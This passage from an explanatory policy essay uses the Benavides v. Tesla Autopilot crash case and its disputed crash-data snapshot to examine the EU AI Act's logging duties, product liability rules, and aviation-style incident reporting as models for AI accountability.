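### The search for the snapshot

Corporal David Riso, who investigated the crash for the Florida Highway Patrol, asked Tesla for the data in May 2019. Riso testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated what to write in a letter instead. Tesla sent him entertainment-system data with call logs and a copy of the owner's manual. Electrek infers that the lawyer worded the letter to keep the snapshot from the police.

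In June, Riso took the car's media and Autopilot computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data and told him that it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Powering on the computer risked letting automatic processes, such as software updates, overwrite the snapshot.

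The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and an annotated video in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla found video from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs. Tesla said it found no snapshot under either ID and concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had no more log data.

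The police still had both computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them that August. In October they gave a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents to greentheonly, a self-described hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. Thadani and Siddiqui report that he found the data within minutes at a Starbucks near Miami airport, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted it had had the data from the start.

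### Negligence or concealment

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They asked Bloom to rule in their favour, or at least to treat it as established that the car was defective. Tesla said it had searched in good faith and had at worst been negligent. Its lawyer told jurors that the company would "never think about hiding" data showing that McGee had time to react.

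In April 2025 Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but she was "not persuaded" that it had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She noted that the plaintiffs by then had everything they had requested, three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their legal and expert costs for recovering and analysing the snapshot.

At trial, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database, but did not know how or why. This is hard to reconcile with Tesla having had the data all along. Someone may have removed the index entry or one copy while the contents survived elsewhere on the servers.

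Electrek reports that Tesla produced the original file in May 2025, while facing a sanctions hearing. Bloom had already decided the sanctions motion in April, so Electrek's chronology may be unreliable. A complete history of who opened, moved or deleted the file would be better evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyer alleged at trial that Tesla had used the snapshot in its own analysis of the crash. If the history showed an engineer doing that in 2019, Tesla's later statements that it had no snapshot would be much harder to attribute to a failed search.

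According to CleanTechnica (2025), a judge in a different Florida court reached a harsher conclusion that October, finding that Tesla had disregarded two 2023 orders to hand over test records "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard". Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of test material four days before the hearing. flyingpenguin's *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, a blog post critical of Tesla, reports that the company blamed copying errors and misunderstandings, and that another judge later recommended leaving Tesla's pleadings in place. These findings concern a separate case, so they do not show that anyone hid the Benavides snapshot.

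None of this suggests that fear of a lawsuit changed what the car recorded. Any distortion affected who could obtain the record, and the court did not find it deliberate.

### Two accounts from one log

After the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial and used much of the same data to argue that McGee alone had caused the crash.

| Data | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's argument |
|---|---|---|
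| Accelerator and speed | Autopilot was still on and steering | McGee had overridden cruise control and was driving the car himself |
| Tahoe and pedestrian detected | The car should have warned McGee or braked | An attentive driver had time to stop |
| Type of road | Tesla should have blocked Autopilot there | McGee was responsible for deciding where to use it |
| Earlier warnings about inattention | Tesla knew about the misuse and did too little | McGee ignored the safeguards |

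The data showed that the car's sensors had detected the Tahoe, but the log alone could not explain why the car did not brake. Tesla said the detection came from "shadow mode", software that collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. It argued that the emergency brakes available in 2019 were designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that braking for objects elsewhere would have caused dangerous false alarms. Even the plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, had not conclusively said before trial that the emergency brakes should have come on. If Tesla's explanation is correct, the problem was a limit in the design, which would need a different repair from a fault in the braking system.

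The two sides also counted the warnings differently. According to the facts in Bloom's June order, McGee received no other alerts after the message about braking, 66 seconds before impact. But the same order mentions the alert when Autopilot switched off. Tesla later counted one audible and four visual warnings in the final 75 seconds. The accounts could mostly agree if several of those warnings came in the first nine seconds of that period. Tesla's count would then be less impressive than it sounds, because McGee would have had almost no warning during the last minute. A list of alerts with exact times would settle this better than either total.

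The manual said that Autosteer, the steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on two-lane country roads like this one. Moore testified that the car's map data marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone". Tesla said in its motion that it had flagged the route for reduced speed. Both may be describing the same flag, which could have triggered the 45 mph limit even if it wasn't meant to switch Autopilot off. An investigator would need Tesla's definition of the flag as well as its value.

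Records from earlier trips were at least as useful. In the three months that McGee owned the car, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on using Autopilot. On the final trip he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from a second lockout. These records are evidence of McGee's inattention, but they also show that the safeguard was weak, because a driver could reset it in moments.

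The regulator NHTSA later concluded from other crashes that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla issued a recall. Mary Cummings, another expert for the plaintiffs, thought the recall's changes would "probably" have led Tesla to suspend McGee's access before the day of the crash.

The car was also limited in what it could record about McGee himself. Tesla said the system had detected his hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, while a lawyer for the plaintiffs told the jury that the snapshot showed them off it. Hands on the wheel would not show that McGee was watching the road, and he admitted that he was not. Tesla's system checked for hands, while a few other cars in 2019 used a camera to check whether the driver was paying attention. Tesla's choice to check for hands limited both the safeguard and the evidence about why it failed.

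No log could show what McGee would have done without Autopilot. Cummings accepted that McGee might still have been distracted, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in cars without Autopilot. McGee told the 911 operator that he had dropped his phone and been looking down, so he is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone. Still, on their own, his words and the pedal data would have supported only an account of a careless driver. The plaintiffs had sued before they recovered the snapshot, and they already had some video, but the snapshot let them show jurors what the car had detected.

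That evidence survived partly by luck. If the police had scrapped the computers, or someone had switched them on and overwritten the chip, the plaintiffs would have depended on Tesla finding its own copy. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not repeat the recovery on a car that crashed today.

### The verdict and the appeal

Tesla wanted Bloom to rule that McGee was solely responsible. Stempel (2025) reports that she refused in June 2025, partly because McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed claims that Tesla had built the car incorrectly or negligently misrepresented it, but let the jury consider claims about its design and warnings.

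In August the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury put Angulo's damages at $70 million, of which Tesla owed $23.1 million. Tesla also owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

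Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that jurors accepted the plaintiffs' two main criticisms of the design: that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. The data provided evidence for both.

The dispute over the missing snapshot may also have increased the award. Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew its car was defective. Cummings told reporters she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was not a juror, and nobody has shown how much the dispute affected the verdict. But a company deciding how carefully to search for a log could reasonably fear a jury's reaction more than legal costs like those Bloom ordered Tesla to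 pay.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending as of July. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026) reports. With that limit, Tesla would owe about $128 million in punitive damages and $170 million in total.

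Tesla has settled other cases before trial. One concerned a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The terms are confidential, according to IT之家 (2026), which also describes a June settlement over a pedestrian's death. Families may have good reasons to settle, but the public then loses the chance to see the cars' data examined in court.

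### What federal crash reports leave out

Federal crash reports are another source of information. In 2021, two years after the Florida crash, NHTSA ordered manufacturers to report serious crashes if a driver-assistance system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A fatal crash like McGee's would therefore have to be reported, even though Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before impact.

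A rule that counted only systems still running at impact would miss such crashes. It would also give manufacturers an incentive to have the system switch off whenever a collision looked unavoidable. A late shutdown may have an innocent reason, such as software reaching a situation it cannot handle, but the 30-second rule counts the crash without requiring anyone to establish the reason first.

However, the rule also counts some crashes that had little to do with the system. If a driver switches Autopilot off and causes a crash 25 seconds later, the manufacturer still has to report it. Manufacturers also differ in how quickly they learn about crashes. A company whose cars upload data automatically may report crashes that another company never hears about, so a higher total does not necessarily mean a company's cars are more dangerous.

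NHTSA let companies ask it to withhold three parts of a crash report from the public: the software version, whether the car was operating where the system was designed to work, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has routinely asked it to withhold all three, arguing that competitors could use the information. That reason is plausible, and NHTSA still receives the full report, so the redactions don't prove that Tesla fears lawsuits. But the withheld details are among the most useful for diagnosing a crash. For a crash like McGee's, the public report could include the speed and the type of road but omit whether Tesla had designed Autopilot to work there.

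## European logging duties and the protected model of aviation

The US regulator tells carmakers which crashes to report, but not what their driver-assistance software must record. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires "high-risk" systems to keep automatic logs. A separate EU directive on defective products penalizes companies that withhold evidence from a court. Aviation rules took away much of the choice about what to record decades ago. They require recorders to run on every airline flight and legally protect people who explain what the recorders cannot show.

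### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify dangerous situations or substantial changes to the system. It must also help the provider (the company that supplies the system) monitor it after sale, and the deployer (the organization that uses it) monitor its operation.

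For most systems, the rule lists only these purposes and does not specify what the log must contain. But logs for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database, must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Even that list covers the input only for searches that found a match, so an investigator could study a false match but not a missed one. If a sepsis alert system were logged the same way, its records would cover every alert but none of the patients it missed.

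Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Both must keep logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but other laws, especially on data protection, can override the minimum.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 generally gives the provider no more than 15 days to report after learning of the incident, or ten if someone has died. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Switching on the damaged Autopilot computer in the Benavides case risked that kind of alteration. For medical devices, however, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the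 EU's medical device rules govern the reporting of injuries to patients.

### Delayed dates and an unsettled scope

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on the market can remain exempt until its design changes significantly.

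One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Each company therefore has to decide for itself which events Article 12 covers.

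It is also uncertain how much of the Act will apply to hospital software. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* that the omnibus kept medical devices under the Act, though simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves are not high-risk. The Commission can now waive particular duties where device law offers equivalent protection. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that a separate proposal from December 2025 would move device law to another part of the Act's annex, after which only a few of the Act's provisions would apply to medical devices.

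Campaigners and industry disagreed about a similar move during the omnibus negotiations. The campaign group Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, replied in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that logging and other safeguards would remain and that specialist device assessors would check them.

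For logging, the answer depends on whether the final device rules include a duty as specific as Article 12, which is itself not very specific. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted on revising device law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The warning may be right even though its members have a commercial interest in independent testing.

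### A presumption against companies that withhold evidence

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will affect lawsuits sooner. It replaces rules from 1985, counts software as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

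Once an injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and require a company to present its evidence in an easily understandable form. Such a rule could have helped the Benavides family's lawyers, who wanted an annotated video as well as raw crash data.

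If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to prove otherwise. Unlike the harshest American penalties for lost electronic evidence, this presumption does not depend on intent, so a careless search for a log could cost a company more in Europe.

The directive also provides that a mistake by a third party, such as a nurse, does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured patient. Tesla owed only a third of the compensation in the Benavides case, but under the European rule a manufacturer could owe the victim the full amount and then have to recover a share from whoever else was responsible. A log that shows only the nurse's click would therefore do little to defend the manufacturer against the patient's claim, though it might still help in a dispute with the hospital.

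The disclosure rule applies only to evidence that the defendant has. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who can be held liable. A company that deletes its logs after six months may have nothing left to disclose and could argue that it has withheld nothing.

A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, for instance because of technical complexity. A missing log could add to that difficulty, but courts have yet to decide how much weight to give it.

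The hospital may also hold the log that the patient needs to sue the manufacturer. The directive requires defendants to disclose evidence, but a hospital is not normally liable under it unless it built or substantially modified the tool. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap by letting courts order providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. Patients who accuse a hospital of negligence must therefore rely on national rules, which vary.

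The liability rules take effect almost 20 months before the logging duty reaches medical devices, which gives researchers a useful period to study. If manufacturers shorten their retention periods in Europe during those months, but not for the same products in the United States, fear of the new directive would be a good explanation. New privacy guidance could have the same effect, so researchers would need to check what else had changed.

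### What a minimum log would explain

Suppose a European hospital uses the sepsis alert from the opening example, and the Act's logging duty applies to the alert. The manufacturer interprets Article 12 narrowly and records only software errors, the times of alerts and who responded. A fuller log would add the inputs, model version, score, threshold and any muted alerts.

| Why the patient's sepsis went untreated | Narrow log | Fuller log |
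|---|---|---|
| The software stopped running | Shows the cause | Shows the cause |
| A blood test never reached the model | Misses it | Shows the cause |
| The hospital set the threshold too high | Misses it | Shows it if compared with other patients |
| Muting hid a later alert | Misses it | Shows the cause |
| The nurse had seen many false alerts that night | Shows the number of alerts | Shows it if linked to patients' outcomes |
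| The nurse phoned a doctor who never came | Misses it | Misses it |
| The model had learned from too few similar patients | Misses it | Misses it without development records |

A regulator would have a good argument that the narrow log breaks the rule, because nobody can properly monitor a prediction model without a record of its predictions. But there is no standard, so the manufacturer could argue that alerts and errors are the "events" that matter.

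The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide to meeting Article 12, recommends logging each use of a model with its accompanying information, so that staff can find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour and notice when the data start to drift from the training data. It also recommends tracking training experiments and giving each dataset and training run a unique identifier. An investigator could then trace one bad score back to the data that produced the model, which would help with the last row of the table.

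*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, errors and model versions are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who is doing what. The paper proposes also recording when authority passes between a person and the system, when someone checks the system's work, how misunderstandings are repaired, and who owns the final decision.

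AI agents make this confusion more likely. An agent might read sepsis alerts overnight and decide which ones to forward. Its log could contain every action it took and still not show that the nurse believed the agent was watching a patient whom the agent's instructions left to the nurse. Keeping every component's inputs and outputs, as Ezell and colleagues advise, would help reconstruct what the agent did, but the handover would need its own record.

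The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline had to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. Neither example tests whether the extra records help investigators find more causes. Some of the proposed fields mainly assign responsibility. A tired nurse who must click "I own this decision" 30 times a night would be easier to blame, but the log might contain no more information about the alert.

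### Why a company might log narrowly

A duty to keep logs gives companies little reason to make them useful, as the thin log in the opening calculation showed. The European rules can also penalize a company for withholding a record, but the company may avoid that penalty if the software never made one.

Suppose 100 patients are injured, and a full log would prove a defect in 40 of the cases. With only a narrow log, the company loses the cases in which the court presumes a defect and wins the rest. The narrow log therefore helps the company if courts presume a defect in fewer than 40 cases. For a safer product, with defects in only ten cases, it helps only if courts presume a defect in fewer than ten. The directive's presumption of defect is therefore weakest against the companies with the worst products, unless judges apply it more readily when logs are narrow.

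Other parts of the directive reward fuller records, so a company that expects its product to perform well has good reason to record a lot. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but this would be hard to prove without test results and a history of the software. It can also use a log to rebut a presumption.

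Storage costs would not justify a narrow log for a tool like this. If a hospital with 500 occupied beds scored every patient each 15 minutes for 183 days, and each entry took up 2,000 bytes, the log would need

500 × 96 × 183 × 2,000 bytes ≈ 17.6 billion bytes,

or less than 18 gigabytes. Making the log secure and connecting it to the hospital's other systems would cost more, but the volume of data is small.

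Privacy is a better reason to limit logging, because a full log contains health information about thousands of patients who came to no harm. But a threshold or a model version contains no patient information, so a log that names the nurse and omits the threshold is hard to defend on privacy grounds. A company's choice of fields would therefore be better evidence of its motive than how much it records.

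Nobody has yet observed manufacturers acting on this incentive. The device rules have not taken effect, so nobody can yet compare what manufacturers log before and after them.

### How aviation separates causes from blame

Aviation regulators specify what data an airliner must record, so an airline cannot comply by recording only which pilot was flying. A modern American airliner's flight data recorder must capture 88 kinds of measurement, including speed, altitude and the position of the controls, and keep at least the last 25 hours of data. A second recorder captures voices and other sounds in the cockpit.

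Retention can still fail, as it did after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024. The voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and nobody stopped it in time, so it recorded over the emergency before investigators could retrieve it. The two-hour limit had protected pilots' privacy, but it had also made the evidence depend on someone remembering to switch off the power. Congress responded that year by requiring recorders that keep 25 hours.

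Aviation also separates accident investigation from enforcement. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine an airline or suspend a pilot's licence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handles enforcement.

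Section 1154 of title 49 of the US Code stops people who sue over an accident from using the board's report as evidence. They can still use the investigators' factual reports, question the investigators about what they found, and demand maintenance records and emails from the airline through discovery. They can obtain the cockpit voice recording only if a judge listens to it privately and decides that the public transcript is not enough for a fair trial.

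Aviation's secrecy is fairly narrow. It protects the board's conclusions and some sensitive sources but leaves most of the facts available to victims. The US Patient Safety Act and the proposed privilege for investigating cyber breaches separate facts from analysis in a similar way. But airliners must carry recorders, and crash investigators can seize the wreckage, so a record of the facts is much more likely to exist after a crash than after a medical error or a cyber breach.

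### Confidential reports and limited immunity

Flight recorders do little to explain mistakes that end safely. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake a few weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

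The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over their licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts can call a pilot for more detail before they remove the names and add the report to a public database.

If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA will normally waive any fine or suspension, though it can still record the violation. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, a lack of competence, or pilots who committed another violation in the previous five years. The FAA also cannot use the report itself for enforcement unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

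NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. NASA has used them to send thousands of alerts about hazards such as confusing charts and runway markings. This is good evidence that people in a dangerous profession will describe their own mistakes in large numbers, and that others can use what they write.

The number of aviation reports is weaker evidence that immunity is the reason people file them. Pennsylvania's hospitals and other health facilities filed three times as many in 2024 under a state law that makes reporting compulsory, without aviation's waiver of penalties. The aviation reports also don't show how common a mistake is, because pilots choose whether to send them. Airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved.

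The waiver also mainly covers punishment by the regulator, not lawsuits by passengers. That may make it more relevant to hospitals, where staff often fear blame and discipline more than lawsuits.

### Why the model may not transfer

American airline pilots hold licences that the government can suspend, so a waiver of suspension is valuable to them. Nurses also hold licences, but an engineer who tunes a sepsis model usually does not. The engineer may worry most about being dismissed, and the government's waiver doesn't bind employers.

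Crashes are also hard to miss, whereas hospital staff often don't recognize an AI failure. A confidential reporting system would not solve that problem without software that compares predictions with outcomes and flags discrepancies.

The United States also has no equivalent of the NTSB for hospital AI. The European authorities that will receive reports under the AI Act can investigate, but the same enforcement system can impose fines. When the FAA combined those roles in 1975, pilots hesitated to come forward. The Act lets authorities consider a company's own disclosure when setting a fine, but this is a much less certain reward than aviation's waiver.

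Pilots have one more incentive that AI developers lack. They are on the plane.

### The objection from victims

Families can reasonably object when investigators learn why a relative died but the rules limit how families can use the findings. In NTSB investigations, the airline and the manufacturer can contribute engineers as official parties, but families' lawyers cannot take part. The board needs the engineers' expertise, but a company that helps investigate its own product has a chance to influence the findings and learns about the evidence before the families do.

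A British case shows that a court can protect some sources and release others. After a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing 11 people, the police asked the High Court for material held by the accident investigators. In 2016 the court released film from cameras in the cockpit, but withheld statements the pilot had made to the investigators. It accepted that people would be less candid in future if the police could obtain such statements. The court relied on judgement rather than a measured effect, but the distinction makes sense because the pilot could have refused to talk, while the cameras would have recorded the same flight whatever the law.

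An AI log is more like the film, and a nurse's account of why an alert seemed wrong is more like the statement. Protecting the account might make the nurse franker, but protecting the log would take evidence from an injured patient without making the log more accurate.

### Proposals for AI

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes combining mandatory reports of some incidents with voluntary reports and reports from the public. Voluntary reports could include near misses that a mandatory rule would probably not cover, and the public could report harm that a company had not noticed or did not want to mention.

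California has adopted a partly confidential reporting system for the largest AI developers. A 2025 law, SB 53, requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and exempts the reports from public records requests. The law concerns catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a failed sepsis alert. The exemption also gives much less protection than aviation's system does, because a plaintiff could still request the company's own records in a lawsuit.

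A closer copy of the aviation model would let the nurse report the dismissed alert to a body with no power to punish anyone. The hospital's software would automatically attach the score, threshold and alert history. If the nurse had made an honest mistake and reported it promptly, the licensing board would waive any penalty. The law would also have to stop the hospital from penalizing the nurse. The patient's family would keep the right to the log.

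Extending the same immunity to the manufacturer is harder to justify. A nurse who avoids suspension gains little if the fault continues, while a company may keep selling the product. If reporting a defect protected a company from liability, it could report every weakness it knew about and postpone the repairs. A narrower rule could protect the company's written explanation but leave it fully liable for the harm, provided the log was detailed enough for someone else to work out what happened.
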